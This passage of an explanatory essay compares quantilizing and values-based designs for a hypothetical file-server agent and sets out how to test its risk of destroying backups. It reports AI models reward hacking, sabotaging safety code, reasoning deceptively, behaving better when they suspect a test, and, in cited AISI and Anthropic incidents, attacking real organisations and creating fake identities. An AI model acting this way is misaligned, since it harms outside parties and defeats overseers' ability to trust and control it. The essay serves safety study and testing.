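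Whether a quantilizer meets the condition depends on its base distribution and on *q*. If the three endings are equally likely under the base distribution and *q* = 2/3, the agent picks evenly between the two best endings. It survives at least half the time under every order, and always when death ranks last. If the base distribution instead gives death 98% and each fruit 1%, then with *q* = 0.5 the fruits fill at most 2 of the top 50 percentage points, so the agent dies at least 96% of the time whatever the scores are. With the same distribution and *q* = 0.01, the top-ranked ending fills the whole top 1%, so the agent survives under four of the six orders, just as a maximizer does.

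MIRI's reply therefore works only while *q* is much larger than the base probability of the worrying behaviour. The theorem is also limited because it counts all rearrangements of an agent's settings equally, and designers don't choose goals that way. It shows what most possible goals would favour, but doesn't give the probability that a particular file-server agent will resist being switched off.

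### Settling for good enough

Quantilization is a more precise version of an older idea, *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan whose score reaches some threshold. Satisficing alone has no comparable guarantee, because it doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent carries out. With a threshold of 60, deleting temporary files, compressing logs and deleting the backups are all acceptable, so an agent that always chose to delete the backups would still be satisficing. MIRI's post adds that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

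The guarantee holds again if the agent must take the first random draw that reaches the threshold, because the agent is then a quantilizer with *q* equal to the share of draws that qualify. For the five-terabyte target, that share is two in 10,000, so the guarantee limits the chance of harm to 50%, which is also the actual rate. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do harm in only 1% of those tasks, but it would reach the target in only 2% of them. When ordinary plans almost never succeed, no value of *q* makes the agent both useful and safe.

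### Quantilizing with language models

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A researcher who had proposed risk-averse AIs called it a cool idea in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, but said that how to train one is an open problem.

Sampling avoids that problem, since a language model can draft 1,000 plans and ordinary software can pick one of the top ten at random. Training the model to behave this way is harder. The usual limit on KL divergence restricts only an average across plans, so it can't substitute for a limit on each plan.

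Recent experiments with trained models have mostly used a relative of quantilizing called soft best-of-N. The agent draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is chosen by the designer. A very large T gives a random draw from the generator, and a very small T gives best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues found that with a well-chosen setting, this rule reached the highest true reward without the later decline. Khattar and colleagues tried it on their robot tasks with 75 candidates, reasoning that no single overestimated score should decide the choice.

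Soft best-of-N can't make a plan more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it chooses from N draws. But its choice depends on the size of the scores, not only on their ranking as a quantilizer's does. If the evaluator gave the backups plan 9,600 points instead of 96, soft best-of-N would choose it almost every time it was drawn, while the quantilizer would choose it no more often than before.

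Neither rule corrects the evaluator's scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* tries to, by lowering the scores of answers the evaluator is uncertain about instead of keeping the agent's choices close to the generator. If deleting the only backups looked unfamiliar enough, this could move the plan out of the top 1%. A quantilizer can't change a plan's rank, and as long as the harmful plans rank highest, it will carry them out at least as often as the generator proposes them.

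## Choosing by the agent's own values

A quantilizer limits how often the file-server agent deletes the backups, but deleting them still scores 96 and ranks first. An agent that cared whether the company could restore its files would reject that plan whatever it scored. Turner thinks designers should aim for an agent like this instead of defending an evaluator against an agent that wants high scores. Shah replied that designers can also fail to give an agent good values, and that the agent will then pursue the wrong values just as hard.

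### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner imagines two versions of a schoolboy whose mother chooses what he will care about. The first, *evaluation-child*, wants his mother to judge him hard-working and well-behaved. The second, *value-child*, wants to work hard and behave well.

Each morning, evaluation-child thinks of some plans for the day. He uses a mental model of his mother to predict each plan's consequences, score it for hard work and for good behaviour, and add the two scores. He carries out the plan with the highest total. At first this makes him work hard, and his mother would see little difference between him and value-child.

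The two children behave more differently as they get cleverer. Suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans slightly higher if they involve time near the teacher. Evaluation-child's model of her includes this bias, so he works a little less and spends more time at the gym. Later he studies the model, looking for anything that makes it return a large number. Perhaps he finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on an unused blackboard with his head tilted 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. This behavior follows from the motive his mother chose and succeeded in giving him.

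Value-child also predicts the consequences of his plans, and he drops any plan he expects to involve slacking off because he doesn't want to slack off. The blackboard trick doesn't appeal to him, since scribbling symbols isn't hard work. He also has a reason to protect his values as he grows up, because a future self who cared less about work would do less of it. Turner accepts that a superintelligent value-child might still cause trouble in some other way.

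Both boys judge their plans, but only evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer. He would welcome an overrated plan, and value-child would want to avoid it.

### How a value shapes which plans come to mind

Turner also describes value-child's first day at school. The boy meets his friends outside, and they start talking about the video game *Fortnite*. He predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game during his first class, mathematics. Because he cares about working hard, this prediction bothers him. He looks for the cause, realises it is the conversation, and wants to get away from it. He asks one friend about the third homework problem and starts walking.

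Because he cares about his work, he notices a bad prediction, then its cause, and then one way to remove that cause. He never lists all the ways he could spend the morning. Plans for deceiving his mother don't come up, because nothing he cares about leads him to look for them. This is how Turner explains where an agent's two or three plans come from.

Turner sketched the same idea as a program for an agent that wants diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and asks a learned model for five possible changes. It predicts the consequences of each change and accepts the first one that its concern for diamonds favours. It then asks for five more, and continues until it can't find an improvement. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out.

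This agent never considers more than five candidates at once, but after 200 rounds it may have considered 1,000, and each round builds on the last. The limit of N · *q* doesn't apply to this kind of repeated revision. The small candidate sets therefore offer little protection by themselves, and Turner relies on the agent's ability to predict its own reasoning and avoid lines of thought that would only fool it.

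This should help with errors the agent can foresee. For example, the file-server agent might know that it misjudges unfamiliar deletion commands and so avoid them. But it can't avoid a mistake it has no reason to suspect. If it wrongly believes that a folder contains duplicates, deleting the folder will seem harmless however much it cares about the data.

Some of these mistakes could be terrible. One of Turner's readers imagined value-child learning some popular neuroscience, concluding that surgery would make him harder-working, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen.

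One value can also lead an agent to misjudge whether a plan serves another. Turner gives the example of someone who wants a golden laptop and tells themselves that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. This is motivated reasoning, in which the desire for luxury produces a plan designed to appeal to the person's altruism. A file-server agent that wants both to finish quickly and to protect data could likewise persuade itself that the backups are redundant. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is smart enough to reconcile its values, but this is a guess, since nobody has built such an agent.

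### How wrong a value can be

If an agent searches every plan, the evaluator has to be right about all of them. Turner argues that values don't have to meet this standard. He uses "value" to mean anything that influences an agent's decisions in some range of situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it, planning to get some when they are hungry, and salivating when they hear the word. They would still like candy if they didn't salivate at the word.

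Two people can also have slightly different values and both behave well by either person's values. Turner compares a student who cares a little more about grades with one who cares a little more about learning. The first practises test-taking tricks, and the second forgets some quizzes while reading extra physics books, but both probably do well at school. If one person is obsessed with pink diamonds and another with white ones, Turner expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. He doesn't expect this of an AI that wants high *evaluations* of its diamond-making, although its goal sounds similar.

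Turner argues that an agent uses its values to direct its search, so it isn't searching for flaws in them. This is a good reason to reject the assumption that any imperfect value must lead to disaster. It doesn't show that most imperfections are harmless, and Turner's examples suggest that some aren't. In one, a person whose concept of candy was replaced with that of flowers would eat flowers when hungry.

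It also matters which situations activate a value. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes violent only in one holiday home. If the man knows this, he can stay away from the house and try to change. A commenter pointed out the opposite problem, that a value which works in one situation may be inactive in another where people need it. Suppose the file-server agent learned to protect backups on the company's own machines. If it doesn't treat a copy in cloud storage as a backup, it might delete that copy, and the company could lose everything. A person who misses one chance to eat candy will have plenty more, but the agent can't recover a deleted backup by behaving better the next day.

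### Values that select for the wrong thing

Shah accepted that an agent with good values would avoid the problem Turner describes, but he asked how anyone would produce one. The mother might instead get what Shah calls *almost-value-child*, a boy who values doing challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He isn't deceiving anyone or exploiting an evaluator. He is choosing plans by a value slightly different from the one his mother intended, and he follows it as strongly as he would have followed hers.

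Shah gives two similar examples for the agent that is supposed to make diamonds. A trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced it, which would strengthen the agent's preference for pictures. Or the trainer might reward an agent whose reasoning was "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". That reasoning led to diamonds during training, but the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

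In these cases, unlike that of the missing candy habit, the agent has a complete, working value for the wrong thing. This is worse on Turner's account of how values work, because the agent uses all its planning ability to pursue that value. If administrators praised the file-server agent whenever it freed a lot of space, it might come to value empty disks. It would then delete the backups because doing so empties the disks, even if no evaluator scored the plan.

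How much this matters depends on how likely the agent is to end up with the wrong value. Suppose an agent with the right values compares three random drafts and overlooks the danger in 1% of harmful ones. It would carry out a harmful plan in about 0.0003% of tasks. An agent that values empty disks might do so in nearly every task. If there is a 1% chance that training produced the second agent, the average risk is about 1%, more than 3,000 times the first agent's risk. Reducing the number of drafts would barely change this average.

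Shah also answered Turner's objection that an evaluator-based design works against itself. He said that a similar conflict appears in Turner's design once the people are included, because they try to make the agent's values match theirs while the agent looks for whatever its values favour, including things those people would hate. Another commenter said that the conflict had merely moved "off-stage". The agent thinks it has found an excellent way to make diamonds, but the programmer thinks it has exploited a mistake in its own idea of a diamond.

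In reply to a similar objection, Turner argued that having different values doesn't make an agent hostile. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks he would dislike. But he acknowledged that some differences lead to systematically bad plans, such as when an AI values paperclips and people value love. The file-server agent with the wrong value is closer to the paperclip case. It isn't opposed to backups, but they take up the space it is trying to empty.

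### How an agent thinks and how it came to think that way

A commenter suggested that Turner and Shah were partly answering two different questions, how a finished agent makes decisions and how its makers get it to decide that way. Turner was criticising agents whose reasoning, once they are trained, aims at a high score. Shah's quartz example is about training that goes wrong, which can happen with either design. Training could also produce a bad evaluator, or an agent that wants something other than the evaluator's approval.

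The commenter argues that the evaluator-based design works only if the agent wants high scores from the evaluator and the evaluator withstands everything the agent can think of, whereas the values-based design only needs the agent to want the right result. People can still use an evaluator to train such an agent. For example, researchers have used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone defining a backflip precisely. The commenter interprets the trained robot as trying to do a backflip rather than trying to earn a good rating for one.

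Shah agreed that needing only one success would normally be an advantage, but he doubted that the two requirements are separate. If trainers can't judge an agent's plans accurately, they will reward some bad ones and teach the agent the wrong values. If they can, they already have an evaluator that the agent can't exploit. He called this argument loose and noted a possible gap in it, which is that fairly accurate judgement might be enough to train good values, while an evaluator might have to be almost perfect to withstand a determined agent.

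That gap largely decides the dispute. Let *r* be the chance that the evaluator can withstand the agent, *m* the chance that training with such an evaluator gives the agent the intended motive, and *g* the chance that an exploitable evaluator is still good enough for training values. Then

chance that the evaluator-based design works = m · r,

chance that the values-based design works = m · (r + (1 − r) · g).

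Turner estimates that *r* is about 10% when the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the planner. For illustration, the table assumes that *m* is 70% for both designs.

| Chance that an exploitable evaluator still trains good values (*g*) | Evaluator-based design works | Values-based design works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 7% |
| 50% | 7% | 38.5% |
| 100% | 7% | 70% |

Shah's argument, taken strictly, corresponds to the first row, and Turner's optimism about imperfect training fits nearer the last. In this simple model the values-based design never does worse, but this assumes that *m* is equal for both designs. It might be easier to make an agent want an evaluator's approval than to make it want something as complicated as the company's long-term interests. The commenter doubted this difference would be large.

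By the end of the exchange, Shah and the commenter agreed that neither design is obviously more promising, and that either would benefit if people could understand the reasons behind an agent's decisions. Trainers could see which thoughts they were rewarding, and reviewers could see whether a plan scored well only because it fooled the evaluator. The commenter still favoured the values-based design, because an agent that wants high scores would need this supervision permanently and would not want it to succeed.

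Shah's remaining reason for favouring an evaluator was that people often don't know what they want an AI to value. An evaluator can give high scores to plans that help them find out, and people can change the evaluator later, whereas trained values settle more of the answer in advance. If he had to choose, he would use an evaluator for tasks where people are unsure what they want. This matters little for the file server, since the company already knows that it wants to keep its backups. It matters more for an AI that people want to consult about ethics or long-term aims.

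### How options come to mind in people

Turner believes that people plan much as value-child does. *How We Know What Not to Think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews psychological research on one part of this process, which is how people come to consider some possible actions and not others. It concludes that people by default think of actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

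An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016), proposed that people choose in two stages. Habit first suggests a few actions that have generally worked well in the past. The person then plans more carefully, but only among those few, considering the details of the present case. Their simulations suggest that this is a good compromise between the effort of planning and the quality of the result, and they reported eight experiments in support.

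*Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments that tested the idea with 3,972 US residents. People thought of options using *cached* values, stored estimates of how well an action has turned out before. Cached values require little computation because the person doesn't have to predict anything. They influenced which actions came to mind even when past success was irrelevant to the task. People then used more accurate, case-specific values to choose among the actions they had thought of. Someone deciding what to eat after dental surgery might therefore think of steak and pizza before soup, then reject the steak.

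Suppose someone has 1,000 options whose past and present values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. They think of the three options with the highest past values and choose the one that is best now. On average, their choice will be about 2.2 standard deviations better than a typical option, compared with 0.85 for the best of three random options and 3.24 for the best of all 1,000. About 1.5 of the 2.2 comes from the first stage, which determines the options that come to mind, and the rest comes from comparing them. This fits Shah's point that most of the selection can happen before an agent compares its two or three plans.

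The same calculation shows when habit stops helping or does harm. If past value is uncorrelated with present value, the three options are no better than random ones. If the correlation is −0.5, the best of the three is on average about 0.8 standard deviations worse than a typical option. For example, a file-server agent might have learned that deleting the largest old folder nearly always works. On a backup server, this would be the first plan it thought of and the worst one available, so the agent would avoid it only if the second stage rejected it.

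The experiments therefore support only part of Turner's account. They are good evidence that people choose among a few options and that value affects which ones occur to them. But in his story the boy thinks of leaving because he cares about that morning's class. The experiments found that options come to mind because they have generally worked in the past, and that the details of the present case matter mainly later. Someone who cares about a result may therefore still think of a bad option if it has usually worked.

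*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* argues that people may already do some evaluation while they are generating options. It also distinguishes an option's *intrinsic* value, meaning how pleasant it is to pursue, from its *extrinsic* value, meaning how useful it is for a particular goal. Many people value yoga in both ways. If an agent stored only a single number for each option, that number wouldn't show whether the agent had come to like deleting files for its own sake or had merely found it useful.

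*Retrieval-constrained valuation* (2021) points out that people can't choose a good option if they don't think of it, and models how retrieval from memory limits which options they evaluate. An agent with excellent values could likewise choose the least bad of three deletions because it never thought of asking an administrator. None of these studies measured how often dangerous options come to mind, so they can't supply a rate to replace the 1 in 10,000 in the file-server example.

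### What training does to a model's values

Accurate rewards aren't enough to ensure that training produces good values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and carried on to the end. Every reward had been correct, but the rewards were consistent with the goal "go right" as well as "get the coin". The failure became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

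This agrees with Shah's warning about almost-right values and suggests a practical remedy. If the file-server agent practises only on servers where freeing space does no harm, it earns the same rewards whether it cares about the company's data or just likes empty disks. The training tasks need to include cases where these motives conflict.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic tested what happens when the rewards themselves are wrong. The researchers gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that it could cheat on. One trick made a program exit early in a way that the test software counted as a pass. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that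 the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively about how to appear well-behaved in about half of its answers.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. For the file-server company, an agent's sensible answers about the importance of backups would therefore be weak evidence of what it will do with administrator rights.

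These results support Shah's claim that an evaluator's errors during training can end up in the agent's values, and they suggest that the damage can spread well beyond the tasks where the errors occurred. Another part of the study, however, supports Turner. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the rewards were just as inaccurate as before. What the model learned from the rewards depended partly on what cheating meant in context, so the evaluator's accuracy can't be the only thing that determines an agent's values.

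The experiment doesn't provide a value for *g*. The researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often normal training goes wrong. They also don't show what motivated the model. It may have come to value high scores, in which case training produced something like evaluation-child, or it may have acquired a looser tendency to behave like a cheat.

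Developers can also try to train good conduct directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught two OpenAI models to reason about a written set of principles, including a rule against covert actions, before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. They then measured how often the models took such actions in 26 kinds of test, which covered more than 180 situations and differed greatly from the training tasks.

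| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is a large improvement, and it carried over to unfamiliar situations, as it should if the models had acquired a real value. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when a model believed this and more common when it didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

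If a model can tell when it is being tested, its measured rate of covert action could be far lower than its rate in real work. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, while its rate in real work, where nothing looks like a test, would be 4%. A model that behaves well because it thinks somebody is checking is closer to evaluation-child than to value-child, even if its written principles describe value-child.

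OpenAI has replaced both models since then, but newer ones still misbehave. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently, which suggests that training for good conduct hasn't kept up with training for results. A file-server agent could learn written principles about protecting data and then go through months of reinforcement learning on tasks that reward freeing up space. The company would have to test the agent after the last round of training to find out which had more influence on its behavior.

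## Testing whether the arrangement is safe enough

A reviewer approving the file-server agent needs a credible estimate of the risk per decision. The reviewer first checks where the plans came from, because a measured rate means little without knowing which plans it counts. The reviewer then measures how often the generator proposes harmful plans, varies the number of candidates, and records what the agent does when no plan passes.

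### Tracing the selection

The developers should supply the plans the generator learned from, the scores they used as rewards, and the number of earlier versions they discarded. That number matters because keeping the version with the highest average proxy score also selects for whatever the evaluator overrates.

The reviewer then checks how many plans the agent drafts for a single task. This number has to match the number of plans in the final comparison, because three plans shortlisted from 3,000 drafts can be far riskier than three random draws, even though they look the same. The model provider's bill is a useful check on the agent's own log because it includes text that the agent threw away. Retries also count towards N, so if the agent draws ten plans at a time and tries again whenever none passes, up to five rounds in all, N can be as high as 50.

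If an agent revises each draft several times, one "draw" is a finished draft, and the test has to use the same revision steps, prompt, memory and settings as the working agent.

### How many clean draws are enough

Suppose the company tolerates one harmful clean-up in 1,000 decisions, and the agent compares ten plans. Let *q* again be the chance that one draw is harmful. Best-of-N can multiply that chance by at most N, so the company needs

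10 · q ≤ 1/1,000, which means q ≤ 1/10,000.

To test this, the reviewer draws *n* plans and has people judge them all. If *q* were exactly 1/10,000, all *n* would be harmless with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 draws without a harmful plan are therefore enough. For any small limit, the number needed is roughly three divided by the limit.

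| Tolerated risk per decision | Candidates | Highest allowed *q* | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A small candidate set takes much less work to test, which is a good reason to prefer one. The last row shows the tolerance the company would want for its backups. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision is acceptable only for damage the company can repair.

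A generator whose true rate of harmful plans is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing this test by producing at least one harmful plan in 30,000 draws. A test that allows one harmful plan needs about 47,000 draws. The reviewer has to choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan for 30,000 draws and extend the test only after finding a harmful plan, a generator exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

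The draws should also cover many different tasks. Suppose every harmful plan comes from the 1% of tasks that involve a backup server, and one draw in 100 is harmful on those tasks. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who draws 300 plans for each of 100 tasks has a 38% chance of seeing no harmful plans. Drawing one plan for each of 30,000 tasks lowers that chance to 5%.

Judging 30,000 plans at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Testing whole decisions takes less of people's time, because the agent still drafts 30,000 plans but people judge only the 3,000 it chooses. If about 3,000 complete decisions include no harmful choice, that also shows, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. This result takes any hidden shortlisting into account, but it holds only for the evaluator and the N used in the test. The limit based on single draws holds for any evaluator, so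 the company could replace the evaluator without testing again.

### Estimating a rare harm from fewer draws

A reviewer can also make harmful plans more common on purpose and then correct for the change, a method called *importance sampling*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If p(x) is the original model's probability of producing output *x*, and g(x) is the altered model's, the estimated rate of harm from *k* draws of the altered model is

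(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the altered file-server generator deletes the backups in one draw out of ten, and each such plan is 1,000 times likelier than before. About 50 of 500 draws would be harmful, each would count as a thousandth, and the estimate would be 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through a provider can't use the method without the provider's help.

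The estimate can be too low if the altered model produces too few examples of some kinds of harm. It might write many scripts that delete the backup folder but almost none that shorten the retention period so that the backups expire. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this *under-coverage* and train the altered model to try to prevent it. They estimated events as rare as one in a billion, but only in small models and for events whose true rates they could check independently. With 128 samples per estimate on the model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. That is impressive for such rare events, but the method has not been shown to work for a judgement as complicated as whether a plan destroys the only backups.

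### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability* *p*, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can reveal danger even if no sampled answer was bad, because anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer. They convert *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

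ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed, which is a forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries.

Suppose the company measures the chance of a backup deletion on 1,000 tasks. One task in 100 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁵ per draw, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a fifth, from 5 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another fifth each time the number of tasks rises tenfold.

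| Number of tasks | Chance of a harmful draw on the riskiest task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 1,600 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 360 | Forecast |

With ten candidates, the risk on the worst of 100,000 tasks could be nearly 3%, although no task in the test came close to that.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across up to 500,000 queries. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth when they went from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% were across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts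 were too low.

A tenfold error in the forecast could lead the company to allow ten times too many candidates. The company can therefore use a forecast to reject a bad design early and with little effort, but the forecast can't replace the 30,000 draws.

It also rests on two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) spell out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line has to stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of task that turn out to be riskiest. When they forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer to a toxic prompt with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They suggest training models so that such forecasts become accurate. This worked well in their small experiments, but it doesn't help a company that can't retrain its model.

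### A rate observed in real runs

A limit of 1 in 10,000 looks demanding compared with recent experience. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents can hack into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code.

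AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the necessary instructions. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the incident, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters.

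The 8% also averages over large differences between models. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 were affected (21%), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The usual margin of error, roughly 4% to 15%, is therefore probably too narrow.

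AISI's figure counts an affected run once, however many plans the agent considered, so it isn't a rate per proposed plan. If each run contained 200 equally risky, independent decisions, 8% per run would mean about 1 in 2,300 per decision. With 2,000 decisions, it would mean about 1 in 23,000. Real decisions aren't independent, since an agent that fails at one approach looks for another. One agent's campaign lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report. To estimate *q* from such runs, a reviewer would need a log of every proposal, including the ones the agent rejected.

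Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation. That rate looks nearly 4,000 times lower than the previous figure. But the tests were supposed to have no internet connection, and the agents got out only because of a configuration error, so many of the other runs may never have had the opportunity. The file-server company can't use either figure as its own *q*.

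### Varying the number of candidates

Once the reviewer has a limit on *q*, they can test whether comparing ten plans improves the clean-ups. A single pool of judged plans is enough to estimate true quality at every N smaller than the pool. The judgements must come from a source that doesn't share the evaluator's mistakes. A second model trained on the same scores could repeat them all, so it is much better to run the plans on a copy of the server and then try to restore files from backup. If the proxy score keeps rising with N while true quality levels off, the extra candidates add risk for no benefit, and if true quality falls, N is already too high.

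Random pools will rarely contain the harmful plans that matter most, so the reviewer should also plant some. They could write 300 harmful plans of many kinds, put each one among nine ordinary plans, and record what the agent chooses. If it never chooses a planted plan, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it would choose such plans less than 1% of the times they appear. Together with the 30,000 clean draws, this result would lower the upper bound on the risk per decision to about 1 in 100,000, without the 3,000,000 draws in the table. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because each test has up to a 5% chance of misleading the reviewer.

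The evaluator in the main example would fail immediately. Planting plans produces a real saving only if they resemble the ones the generator would write, and people can plant only plans whose harms they have thought of.

### When no plan passes

The reviewer should also record how often the safety rules reject every candidate, and what the agent does next. Suppose the agent's risk is 0.01% when at least one plan passes. In the other 6% of tasks it switches to a less restricted planner, which does harm 1% of the time. The overall risk is

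0.94 · 0.01% + 0.06 · 1% ≈ 0.07%,

and the fallback causes 86% of it. Clean draws from the main generator reveal nothing about this. Even a test of 3,000 whole decisions would use the fallback only about 180 times, and 180 uses without harm show only that its risk is below about 1.7%. The fallback therefore needs a test of its own.

If the fallback is to ask an administrator, the reviewer should count the requests and measure how long administrators spend on each. At 500 tasks a day, a 6% fallback rate means 30 requests a day. Planting a few requests to delete backups would show whether administrators still read the requests they receive.

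### Signs that a clean result is invalid

The judges may not recognise the harm. If they notice only half of all harmful plans, 30,000 apparently clean draws limit *q* to 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues, who used language models as judges, warn that such judges make mistakes and that a capable enough misaligned system could evade them. Signs of this problem are that judges miss planted harmful plans or approve plans that then do damage on the copied server. AISI's count also depended on how hard its staff looked. An alert about unusual network traffic first led them to one malicious code submission, and they found the other cases by reviewing all 122 runs. AISI is now checking older tests for similar behaviour that it missed.

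Changes in the tasks, even ones that look trivial, can also make a test result worthless. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The test therefore needs many wordings of each task. Once the agent is in use, the company should watch for requests unlike any in the test, and for a fall in the share of ordinary plans that reach their target, as would happen if the target rose from two terabytes to five.

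Retraining the generator on the plans the agent chose brings back the selection that the reviewer traced at the start. A single round of training on the top-scoring tenth can raise *q* tenfold, which would put the risk with ten candidates at about 1%. Retraining also invalidates the old forecast because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, training can change how a model's risk is distributed across tasks. The company can detect retraining by regularly scoring single, unselected drafts for a fixed set of tasks. A jump in their average proxy score suggests that somebody has changed the generator. The same check can catch an unannounced update from the model's provider, or a memory that has filled up with high-scoring plans.

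Finally, the model may behave better when it thinks somebody is testing it, as OpenAI's models seemed to, or it may behave worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, according to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 recognised that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself it was in a simulation. AISI still doesn't know how far its own agents believed they were in a test. Remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning are one sign of this belief, but their absence proves little, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choices.

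A better sign is a difference between the plans the agent proposes in tests and those it proposes for real work. For a few weeks, the agent could draft plans for real tasks while administrators did the work themselves, and judges could rate both sets without knowing which was which. Suppose the judges found no harmful plans among 30,000 from tests but three among 10,000 for real tasks. If harmful plans were equally common in both, all three would come from the real tasks only about 1.6% of the time, so the company should stop relying on the test.
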